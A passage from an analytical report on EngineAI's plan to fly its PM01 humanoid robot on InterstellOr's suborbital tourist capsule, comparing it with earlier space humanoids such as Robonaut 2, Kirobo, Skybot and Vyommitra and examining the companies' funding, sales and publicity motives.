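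NASA launched a pair of climbing legs for its Robonaut 2 robot on 18 April 2014 and planned to check them at the end of June. The astronaut Steve Swanson helped attach them in late August, according to *NASA's Robonaut 2 Droid Gets Its Legs on Space Station*. The upgrade also replaced the robot's two 750 MHz processors with three much more powerful ones.

The first checks went well, but the processors stopped responding while engineers were updating the software. Restarting brought them back for shorter and shorter periods, until they would not start at all. Six crew members spent ten sessions swapping circuit boards, measuring voltages and trying to bypass a cable that looked faulty. In March 2018 Pete Hasbrook, a scientist in the station programme, said the team had determined "pretty conclusively" that there was a short in a circuit board, according to *NASA's Broken Robonaut Will Head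 Back to Earth This Spring*.

After the robot returned to Earth, engineers found that its computers had never had a proper wire to carry current back to the power source. The current had been returning through a thinner path not intended for it. The old processors drew too little power for this to cause a failure, but the new ones drew more, and doubling the current in a conductor produces four times the heat. A connector in the robot's backpack overheated and failed.

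The fault had therefore been in the robot since its first day in orbit, and about three years of successful tests had not revealed it. Rogers blames the design's failure to manage return currents, not the five-month conversion, though such a mistake is easy to miss when a laboratory machine is adapted in a rush. When the team checked the whole electrical system, they found three more unintended paths similar to the first.

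The damage grew as engineers continued to debug the problem, project manager Julia Badger told collectSPACE for its article *Robonaut returns to Earth for repairs after 7 years on space station* (2018). The engineers proposed sending up a bypass cable, but the station programme chose to bring the robot home, and it splashed down on 5 May 2018. Neither Rogers nor collectSPACE reports that it ever took a step in orbit, although its legs had been there for four years.

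Badger called the mission a success because NASA had learned from what went wrong as well as what went right. That's a fair standard for a research project, but a station operator paying for a maintenance robot would find it harder to accept one that needed ten repair sessions and had to be returned to Earth.

By early 2019 the team had repaired Robonaut 2 and was aiming to launch it again that October, though NASA had not assigned it to a flight. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA's Robonaut to Return to Space Station With Legs Attached* also described it as nearly ready. NASA had cancelled the battery backpack the robot would have needed to work away from the station's power supply. No second launch has been reported since.

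The plan for that second flight gives a rough idea of how much crew time a robot takes. Rogers set aside about 11 hours of a trained American astronaut's time, over five sessions, just to check that the robot worked and could move around. NASA engineers had hoped Robonaut would eventually save spacewalkers up to three hours on a task. At three hours saved per spacewalk, Robonaut would have needed four spacewalks to make up for the time spent on those checks alone.

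### Kirobo, a companion with one friend

Kirobo could talk but had no maintenance duties. According to Guinness World Records, its makers wanted to test whether a robot could give psychological support to a severely lonely person, such as an astronaut on a long mission. The University of Tokyo, the robot maker Robo Garage, Toyota, the advertising company Dentsu and Japan's space agency, JAXA, developed it.

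Kirobo left Earth on 4 August 2013, reached the station on 10 August and spoke its first words there on 21 August. Its human partner, the Japanese astronaut Koichi Wakata, did not arrive until November. Dentsu-ho, Dentsu's own publication, dates their conversation experiment to 6 December, while Guinness uses 7 December. Wakata went home on 14 May 2014, and Kirobo stayed until February 2015. They overlapped for only about six months, a third of Kirobo's stay. Since Kirobo spoke Japanese, it probably had little conversation after Wakata left.

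Toyota's *Robot Astronaut Kirobo Awarded Two Guinness World Records™ Titles* (2015) describes the exchange as the first conversation experiment between a robot and a human in space. One of the records was for the highest altitude at which a robot had held a conversation. To learn whether Kirobo eased loneliness, researchers would have had to compare people with and without its company, but the experiment included only Wakata.

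Kirobo is the closest precedent for PM01's seat on a tourist flight. Both projects put a robot among people with no repairs to do, and both bring publicity to the companies behind them. But Kirobo had a defined experiment and a human partner for it, and EngineAI and InterstellOr have announced neither for PM01.

### Skybot F-850, and how it got a ride

Russia's Skybot F-850 was much larger than PM01. It was about 1.8 metres tall and weighed about 160 kg, nearly four times as much. It belonged to the FEDOR series, originally developed for rescue work, and news reports often called it FEDOR. The robot copied the movements of a person wearing control equipment. Android Technics built it, according to Russian Space News (2019), and the experiment was to study how a remotely controlled humanoid might be used in a new generation of crewed spacecraft.

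Skybot went up on a Soyuz that Russia wanted to fly without a crew anyway. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2019) lists three objectives for the flight, none of which involve the robot: to test new guidance and re-entry controls, to check that the spacecraft worked with a different rocket, and to help develop an uncrewed craft for returning cargo. RussianSpaceWeb describes the flight as an opportunity that the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, used to fly the robot. PM01 could similarly fly on one of InterstellOr's two uncrewed tests.

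Skybot's Soyuz launched on 22 August 2019 and failed to dock at its first attempt. The station's crew had to move another Soyuz to free a port for it (NASASpaceflight, 2019), and it docked on 27 August, Moscow time. On 1 September the cosmonauts Alexey Ovchinin and Alexander Skvortsov were only beginning to work with the robot and were still checking its equipment. The robot landed early on 7 September, according to Russian Space News, so they had less than a week for the experiment itself.

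In that time Skybot connected cables and handled tools that cosmonauts use on spacewalks, according to a Roscosmos statement reported in Spaceflight Now's *Soyuz spacecraft, humanoid robot return to Earth after 16-day test flight*. Roscosmos also released a video of Skvortsov controlling the robot with a virtual reality headset. The work took place inside the station, and the published results include no times or error counts. This is decent evidence that a humanoid's hands can do such jobs in weightlessness when a person nearby controls the robot. The tests don't show whether the robot could have done them alone, or with an operator on the ground and a delay of a second or more. Spaceflight Now suggested that Russia might send improved robots to work outside, but this was not a scheduled mission.

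### Has Vyommitra flown?

Vyommitra had not flown by 24 November 2026, and no one had given a launch date earlier than late December. India's space agency, ISRO, plans to fly it on an uncrewed test of Gaganyaan, the country's first crewed spacecraft. On 6 August the science minister, Jitendra Singh, told Parliament that the "half-humanoid" would fly on the first uncrewed mission in the last quarter of the year, according to IANS's *India's 1st human space mission advances after passing human‑rating tests* (2026). Business Today's *Gaganyaan’s first test flight is set for December* (2026) notes that the government had promised the same flight for December 2024 and then for December 2025.

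Recent reports give different launch dates, and February 2027 seems the safer guess. In November Singh spoke of a launch in late December or early January, according to the Marathi newspaper Daily Kesari (2026). India Today reported on 20 November that senior ISRO officials did not expect a launch before February 2027. Four days later ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, denied any delay but promised only a launch "at the earliest opportunity", according to Open Magazine's *Gaganyaan mission* (2026). He said the rocket was ready and that work continued on the part of the spacecraft that goes into orbit.

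According to the headline of Prabhasakshi's *गगनयान मिशन में फिर देरी* (2026), the humanoid Vyommitra will not go on the first Gaganyaan mission. Other November coverage still placed it on board, so this needs confirmation. ISRO plans two more uncrewed flights before it sends people, and Vyommitra could go on one of those.

Vyommitra is about two years late, even though a national space agency backs it and the agency's chairman describes its rocket as ready. InterstellOr has not yet chosen a rocket, so PM01 could be late too.

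### How much can three robots show?

Three robots are too few to establish a failure rate. If Robonaut 2's electrical fault counts as the only serious breakdown, one robot in three failed, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. Even that interval is valid only if the robots were alike, but one was a small talking companion and another weighed 160 kg.

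These cases show that a humanoid can use switches, tools and cables in weightlessness, and that a space agency will let one work beside its crew after a long safety review. They also show that a robot can pass years of tests with a serious fault inside it. Robonaut 2 had a missing wire, which a three-minute flight would have been far too short to reveal.

The earlier humanoids are much weaker evidence about what a modern robot could do by itself. Robonaut 2 relied on engineered routines, machine vision and remote control, and Skybot copied a person's movements. Neither had the kind of trained neural network that now keeps PM01 upright, so their limited independence shouldn't count heavily against EngineAI. The 2025 experiments with Astrobee are a better guide to learned control in orbit.

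Better software would not have fixed the missing wire, though, and it might have exposed the fault sooner. Robonaut 2 failed after NASA gave it more powerful computers. EngineAI would also be tempted to add computing power, because the neural networks that might let PM01 act on its own need more of it than walking does. Every extra processor adds heat and draws more current.

### The "world's first" claim

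EngineAI wants PM01 to become the world's first humanoid robot astronaut, but earlier robots already fit that description in the ordinary sense of the words. NASA described Robonaut 2, which arrived in 2011, as the first human-like robot in space, and Toyota was calling Kirobo a "robot astronaut" in 2015.

The claim might hold if EngineAI defined "astronaut" strictly enough. A job aboard a spacecraft and a pair of legs would not be enough, because Robonaut 2 and Skybot had both, although Robonaut 2 received its legs in orbit. No humanoid robot has yet worked outside a spacecraft, and none of these three ran a mission by making its own decisions. PM01 could be the first to do either, but it would stay inside the spacecraft throughout its only announced flight, and nobody has said that it will make any decisions.

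Several smaller firsts are still within reach:

- **First Chinese humanoid in space.** This may still be open, but PM01 could lose it in early 2027 if any of the robots on CAS Space's Lihong-2 is humanoid. It's also an open question whether some other humanoid, Chinese or foreign, reached space during 2026.
- **First humanoid on a commercial suborbital flight.** Lihong-2 could take this one too. Blue Origin flew an instrumented dummy on New Shepard in 2017, but a dummy with no motors isn't much of a robot.
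- **First mass-market humanoid in space.** This looks the safest. Robonaut 2 and Skybot were specialised machines, while anyone with 88,000 yuan could order a PM01 when it went on sale. The claim would be strongest if EngineAI flew a robot close to the one its customers buy.
- **First humanoid to move under a learned controller in weightlessness.** Engineers would learn the most from this, and EngineAI hasn't claimed it. PM01 would have to be switched on, with a policy trained for free fall.

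If EngineAI wants the national record, a small cargo flight would be quicker than a seat on a tourist capsule. The mass-market record is less urgent, but another manufacturer that sells humanoids could buy a launch first.

### Other plans, and how firm they are

PM01 has company among robots that might go to space, though few of the others are humanoids.

| Project | What exists | Flight | Known backing |
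|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's humanoid work for the Moon | Laboratory robots, plus the returned Robonaut 2 | No known date | A NASA team; no known flight budget |
| Honda and Redwire's laboratory robot | Honda's hand; a concept for the whole system | No station has agreed to take it | Two established companies; no sum published |
| SpaceClaw | One partner's flexible arm has flown; the full robot has not | Due by about February 2027 | Three companies; no sum or rocket named |
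| Vyommitra | A half-humanoid and a rocket | Late December 2026 to February 2027, if it is aboard | The Indian government |
| Embodied Tien Kung | A working humanoid | None; its satellite trial took place on the ground | A Beijing robotics centre |
| PM01 | A humanoid in production | About 2028, on an unfinished craft | No programme budget published |

*NASA wants to send humanoid robots to the moon* (Paul, 2026) describes the work of the Dexterous Robotics Team at Johnson Space Center in Houston. The team's leader, Shaun Azimi, says the aim is to make human exploration safer and more sustainable, without replacing the explorers. Valkyrie, a two-legged prototype that NASA completed in 2013, handed a packed duffel bag to a team member in a 2024 demonstration. Carrying and handing over luggage is less impressive than a somersault but closer to what a lunar crew would need. NASA has no launch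 date, perhaps partly because its problems with Robonaut 2 gave it a better idea of how much work remains.

Honda and the space company Redwire have chosen a narrower job for their robot, which would look after experiments on future private stations. Many of these stations will have small crews and spend long periods empty. Redwire supplies a reaching platform called STAARK, and Honda supplies a hand whose separate fingers sense touch and force. Tomaswick (2026), in *Honda Wants to Put a Robotic Lab Assistant on Future Commercial Space*, found no agreement with any station to use it. The design is still sensible, because swapping sample trays requires a good hand and a long reach but not legs or a head, which the companies have left out. Redwire already manages eight science facilities on the International Space Station, so it knows the work the robot would do.

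SpaceClaw has the most ambitious schedule. Three Chinese companies announced it in August 2026 and promised a first test in orbit within six months, according to 机器之心's *WRC压轴* (2026), which published the partners' own text. 未来宇航 would build and operate the spacecraft, 希云柔控 its two flexible arms, and 超脑未来 the AI model. The robot would approach a moving or spinning object, grip it softly and hold it steady.

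Grasping a spinning object makes the robot turn too. If the two have equal moments of inertia and the object spins at 10 degrees per second about their common axis, they will turn together at 5 degrees per second until the spacecraft stops them. The AI model has to predict this before the arms make contact. In the first test, the model would only choose the robot's actions. Conventional controllers would drive the motors and thrusters, and a separate safety system would limit contact force and collision risk. The design is cautious, but the timetable is reckless given that NASA needed five months just to adapt an existing robot for a fixed base inside a station and the SpaceClaw partners have not named a rocket.

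The project's partners plan to release OrbitBench, a set of simulated tasks that developers can run under zero, lunar, Martian or Earth gravity. OrbitBench could be useful to EngineAI even if the launch slips. If its simulator can accept a humanoid, EngineAI could measure how much worse PM01's controller performs as gravity falls, and publish the result years before a flight.

In January 2026, around the time of EngineAI's announcement, the Chinese humanoid Embodied Tien Kung sent live video through a satellite in low orbit while it collected a document from a driverless vehicle and delivered it to an industrial park near Beijing. The robot itself stayed on the ground, according to Xinhua's *Beijing's 'Embodied Tien Kung' Humanoid Robot Connects to Satellite in Pioneering Trial* (2026). The trial showed that a humanoid can stay in contact where there is no mobile network, which could help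 after a disaster or on a remote island. A robot in orbit would need a different kind of link, because it would move at nearly 8 km per second and pass out of range of any single ground station within minutes.

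## What the companies' funding and sales show about the programme

EngineAI has more than enough money for a small space programme, but it has announced no spending, staff or milestones for one since January 2026. InterstellOr works only on space travel, but its ticket deposits would barely pay for one launch, so it will need investors to fund almost everything else.

### A rich company with few sales

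EngineAI completed eight funding rounds in under three years, according to *一脚踹翻CEO的众擎机器人，野心藏不住了* (张, 2026). The latest, in April 2026, raised $200 million, or nearly 1.4 billion yuan, and valued the company at more than 10 billion yuan. A Henan Investment Group fund and the electronics manufacturer Luxshare Precision led the round.

On 12 June, media reports citing unnamed insiders said that EngineAI had applied confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong and was working with two Chinese investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities, but that the size and date were undecided. The company did not answer a request to confirm this, according to 李 (2026), in *前小鹏系创业者掌舵 百亿估值众擎机器人拟赴港IPO*. EngineAI had become a joint-stock company, a usual step before a Chinese company lists, in January, the same month that it announced a robot astronaut. The timing could easily be a coincidence, since about 30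 other Chinese robot companies were also preparing to list. Investors were interested in the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Unitree's shares jumped 460 per cent when it listed in August.

EngineAI's valuation depends mostly on future sales. It shipped about 400 robots in 2025, while AgiBot shipped 5,168 and Unitree more than 5,500, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that 张 took from Unitree's prospectus. If all 400 had been PM01s sold at the launch price of 88,000 yuan, they would have brought in about 35 million yuan, and the April valuation would be more than 280 times that. The real figure will differ because EngineAI also sells cheaper and more expensive models. The company reported over 500 million yuan in framework orders by January, but 张 points out that such orders often include intentions to buy and staged deliveries, so it is unclear how much of the money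 will arrive.

The new factory could make far more robots than EngineAI has sold so far. It can finish one every 15 minutes, according to the company's May press release, which AAP carried.

### What EngineAI says it spends money on

EngineAI spends most of its research budget on the robot's "brain". Apart from that, its most visible priority is URKL, a fighting league for humanoids. The company presented the league on 9 February, two weeks after the space programme, and promised the champions a gold belt worth about 10 million yuan, the price of three seats on CYZ1. The first event, in July, drew more than 30 million live viewers. Zhao Tongyang, EngineAI's founder, told iFeng that fighting took up only about 10 per cent of the company's resources, though he thought such a league might one day be worth more than the NBA.

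Most of the remaining effort goes into ordinary jobs. According to 李, EngineAI is cutting back on renting out robots for shows and wants to place them in car dealerships and shopping centres, on patrols and in simple logistics. Zhao chose these jobs because they need little or no skilled handling. He doesn't expect complex work with dexterous hands to mature for another two or three years. Repairs outside a space station require this kind of work, so by Zhao's estimate the robots would not be ready for it, even on the ground, until about 2028 or 2029.

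At its developer conference in November, EngineAI promised that it, Henan Investment Group and the fund manager 元禾辰坤 would give partners at least 1 billion yuan of support. The money is for companies, universities and research institutes that help develop commercial uses for the robots, according to 东方财富网's *众擎机器人：将联合河南省投资集团等，为生态伙伴提供不少于10亿元的产业支持* (2026). A university could perhaps use it to study PM01 in weightlessness, but EngineAI didn't mention this. In its release about the conference, EngineAI highlighted two AI models, an inspection system and the fighting league.

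The company's senior appointments have also been unrelated to space. DoNews reported that two former XPeng executives joined in 2026, Chen Yonghai to run operations and Li Liyun, who had led XPeng's work on self-driving cars, as chief technology officer. EngineAI's latest statement about the programme is an April web page that only repeats the January announcement.

This silence means less because the programme need not be expensive. If EngineAI gave it five engineers, each costing 600,000 yuan a year, they would cost 3 million yuan a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the money raised in April. A company of this size would have no reason to report that separately. But EngineAI is very good at publicising its robots, and a video of PM01 learning to turn itself around in a zero-gravity simulation would be cheap to make and probably popular. More than ten months have passed without one, so it seems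 likely that little work has been done.

### Twenty deposits and thirty launches

InterstellOr raised what it called a Pre-A+ round in August 2026, mainly to fund CYZ1. The round's name suggests that the company is at a much earlier stage than EngineAI, which has reached its B round.

A seat on CYZ1 costs 3 million yuan, and China Daily reported that customers can reserve one by paying 10 per cent. InterstellOr has more than 20 bookings. In November it announced a framework order for 30 rocket launches, worth 150 million yuan, according to 投中网.

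| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits from 20 passengers | 20 × 300,000 yuan | 6 million yuan |
| Full fares from 20 passengers | 20 × 3 million yuan | 60 million yuan |
| Price of one launch | 150 million yuan ÷ 30 | 5 million yuan |
| Fares from one full flight | 6 × 3 million yuan | 18 million yuan |
| Seats on 28 crewed flights | 28 × 6 | 168 seats |

The last row assumes that InterstellOr uses two of its 30 launches for the uncrewed tests. It would then have to find nearly 150 more passengers to fill the other flights.

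A full flight would leave 13 million yuan after the 5 million yuan launch to cover the capsule, its upkeep, training, insurance and staff. That could be a reasonable business if the launch price is right, but it looks very low. Zhang Chi, chairman of the investment firm 新鼎资本, told China Economic Net that sending cargo up now costs 50,000 to 70,000 yuan per kilogram. For an 8-tonne capsule, InterstellOr's price comes to 625 yuan per kilogram, roughly a hundredth of that. A suborbital launch needs much less energy, but the rocket still needs engines, tanks and a guidance system. A booster that cost 50 million yuan to build would have to fly ten times to bring its construction cost down to 5 million yuan a flight, before fuel or repairs. InterstellOr therefore seems to be assuming that its suppliers will reuse their rockets many times.

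The order isn't yet a firm purchase either. 投中网's headline says that InterstellOr has ordered the launches, but the company was still inviting bids for them that month. 张's comments about EngineAI's framework orders apply here too. The order could still be useful to InterstellOr before it pays anything, because it gives rocket firms a reason to adapt their designs to CYZ1. More than 50 rocket companies and suppliers and nearly 80 investment firms came to the conference where InterstellOr met potential partners.

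Lei Shiqing, InterstellOr's chief executive, doesn't expect ticket sales alone to support the company. She also wants to sell astronaut training, health programmes, educational trips and merchandise, and she visited the Kennedy Space Center in Florida to see how it turns real missions into attractions at different prices. Publicity is part of what such a business sells. According to 投中网, posts about the January event, where PM01 was on the passenger list, drew billions of views.

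### Did EngineAI pay for the seat?

Nobody has clearly said that EngineAI is paying for the robot's seat. The phrase "paid space tourists" in The Standard might only repeat InterstellOr's description of the whole group. A free or discounted seat would also make sense, because a robot attracts attention and InterstellOr calls EngineAI a partner.

Several other passengers could also be useful to InterstellOr, including the film actor, the space blogger and Liu Baiqi, whose rocket company might bid for the launches. They may all have paid, but a list with so many potential promoters and partners is weak evidence of how many ordinary rich people would buy a ticket.

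At the advertised price, EngineAI would have paid 300,000 yuan to reserve the seat, about the price of three and a half PM01s. The full fare is about 34 times PM01's launch price but very little compared with the April funding round, so a receipt for the ticket wouldn't show that EngineAI was serious about space. A technical agreement with InterstellOr would be better evidence, especially if it covered the robot's power supply, restraints and data recording during the flight.

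The seat is also an expensive way to run an experiment. At Zhang's cargo prices, launching a 42 kg PM01 into orbit would cost between 2.1 and 2.9 million yuan, slightly less than a seat on CYZ1, which provides three minutes of weightlessness. The orbital price doesn't include a spacecraft to carry the robot or a way to bring it back. Even so, a company mainly interested in data would probably get a quote from a cargo operator before paying full price for a passenger seat. The experiment would be good value if InterstellOr provided the seat for free.

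### Virgin Galactic has 700 customers and is running out of money

Virgin Galactic, the American suborbital tourism company, has already carried paying passengers and is preparing a new generation of craft. By 31 October 2026 it had more than 700 reservations, worth about $237 million in expected revenue, according to Jspace News' *Virgin Galactic moves first commercial flight to early Q2 2027* (2026). By comparison, InterstellOr's 20 full fares would total about $9 million.

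Despite these reservations, Virgin Galactic is not financially secure. In the third quarter it lost $59 million on revenue of $0.4 million. It spent $99 million more cash than it took in and ended the quarter with $184 million, which would last less than two quarters at that rate. Its management concluded that there was substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business for another year. That assessment excludes planned ticket revenue and new fundraising, and the company has arranged to sell up to $250 million in shares, so it could still avoid bankruptcy.

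Its schedule has slipped too. In May Virgin Galactic (2026) said it was on track to fly its new ship to space in the last quarter of the year. By November it expected only a first glide test in January, and commercial flights in the second quarter of 2027.

InterstellOr should be able to spend less than Virgin Galactic, because it buys its rockets and develops its capsule in China. But Virgin Galactic's cash outflow in that quarter was about eleven times what InterstellOr would receive if all 20 customers paid in full. Although Virgin Galactic has a much larger order book, both companies' orders still depend on a working spacecraft.

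There is some demand in China. HHtravel, a luxury travel brand owned by Trip.com, sold two Virgin Galactic seats at about 4.35 million yuan each, then raised the price to 5.78 million and sold three more, according to China Economic Net. CYZ1's price is a little over half the higher price. But in China Daily's *5.1m-yuan suborbital space tour listed on Trip.com* (2026), Wei Changren, who founded a tourism finance news site, called the market "a very niche global segment" because customers need good health, a high tolerance for risk and a lot of money.

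InterstellOr described the market more optimistically to the Chinese newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times), calling Blue Origin's tourist flights a regular service and Virgin Galactic's business a model others could copy. Blue Origin has since suspended its flights, and Virgin Galactic is short of money.

In 2014, 305 Chinese customers also reserved five-minute space trips at nearly $100,000 each with the Dutch company Space Expedition Corp, according to The Star's *300 snap up fiveminute outer space ride* (2014). The trips depended on Lynx, a small rocket plane whose American maker, XCOR Aerospace, went bankrupt in 2017 without finishing or flying it.

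### Is the programme mainly publicity?

There is a fairly strong case that the plan serves as publicity. EngineAI wants investors and InterstellOr wants customers, and a robot astronaut helps both get noticed. If EngineAI lists its shares before 2028, it will have benefited from the announcement before anyone can see whether PM01 flies. It has also avoided setting a target it could miss, whereas the partners in SpaceClaw, the Chinese project to grab objects in orbit, gave themselves six months to attempt it.

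Analysts and journalists have raised similar doubts about related projects, though not about PM01's trip. Wang Jiaxi of the consultancy CCID told China Economic Net that no space tourism company makes a steady profit yet, and that until crewed flights become routine, the workable business is mostly on the ground, in science education and brand partnerships. PM01's seat fits that description well. After Deep Blue Aerospace sold its two suborbital tickets online in under four minutes, 樊, 杨 and colleagues asked in *船票4分钟售罄,中国人的“太空游”真的来了?* whether the sale was a gimmick. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the American robot maker Agility Robotics, warned that people draw more misleading conclusions from a dancing humanoid than from a dancing robot arm. A humanoid strapped in beside human passengers could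 mislead people in the same way, because it would look like an astronaut even if it couldn't do an astronaut's job.

The counterargument is that new industries often start with small, showy projects that can lead to real engineering. Lei says investors in 2023 found her idea too much like science fiction, and she was glad if they didn't take her for a fraud. Three years later, her company has dropped a full-size capsule and brought rocket makers to a conference. Liu Yuzhang of the industry site Taibo told China Economic Net that tourism will earn less than satellite internet but requires more reliability, which pushes suppliers to improve. Yang An of Beihang University thinks tourism encourages companies to build spacecraft they can maintain and fly again.

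EngineAI's history partly supports this reply. Its somersault video was also publicity, and the fall tests in Singapore later confirmed that PM01 could do a somersault. But EngineAI had already trained the robot to do one when it released the video, whereas the publicity for the space programme has come before the capability.

The publicity explanation therefore fits EngineAI better than InterstellOr at the moment. InterstellOr wouldn't need to hire spacecraft engineers or test landing systems if it only wanted attention. It may be far too optimistic about its costs and dates, but it seems to be trying to build the capsule.

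The accounts can't show what either founder intends, and a small team at EngineAI could be working on PM01 without announcing it. If the Hong Kong listing goes ahead, EngineAI will have to publish a prospectus explaining how it plans to spend the money it raises. A section on space would be good evidence of a real programme. Leaving it out would prove less, since a project costing a few million yuan might be too small to include. For InterstellOr, a large non-refundable payment to a rocket maker would be more convincing than another famous passenger, because InterstellOr would lose that money if CYZ1 never flew.
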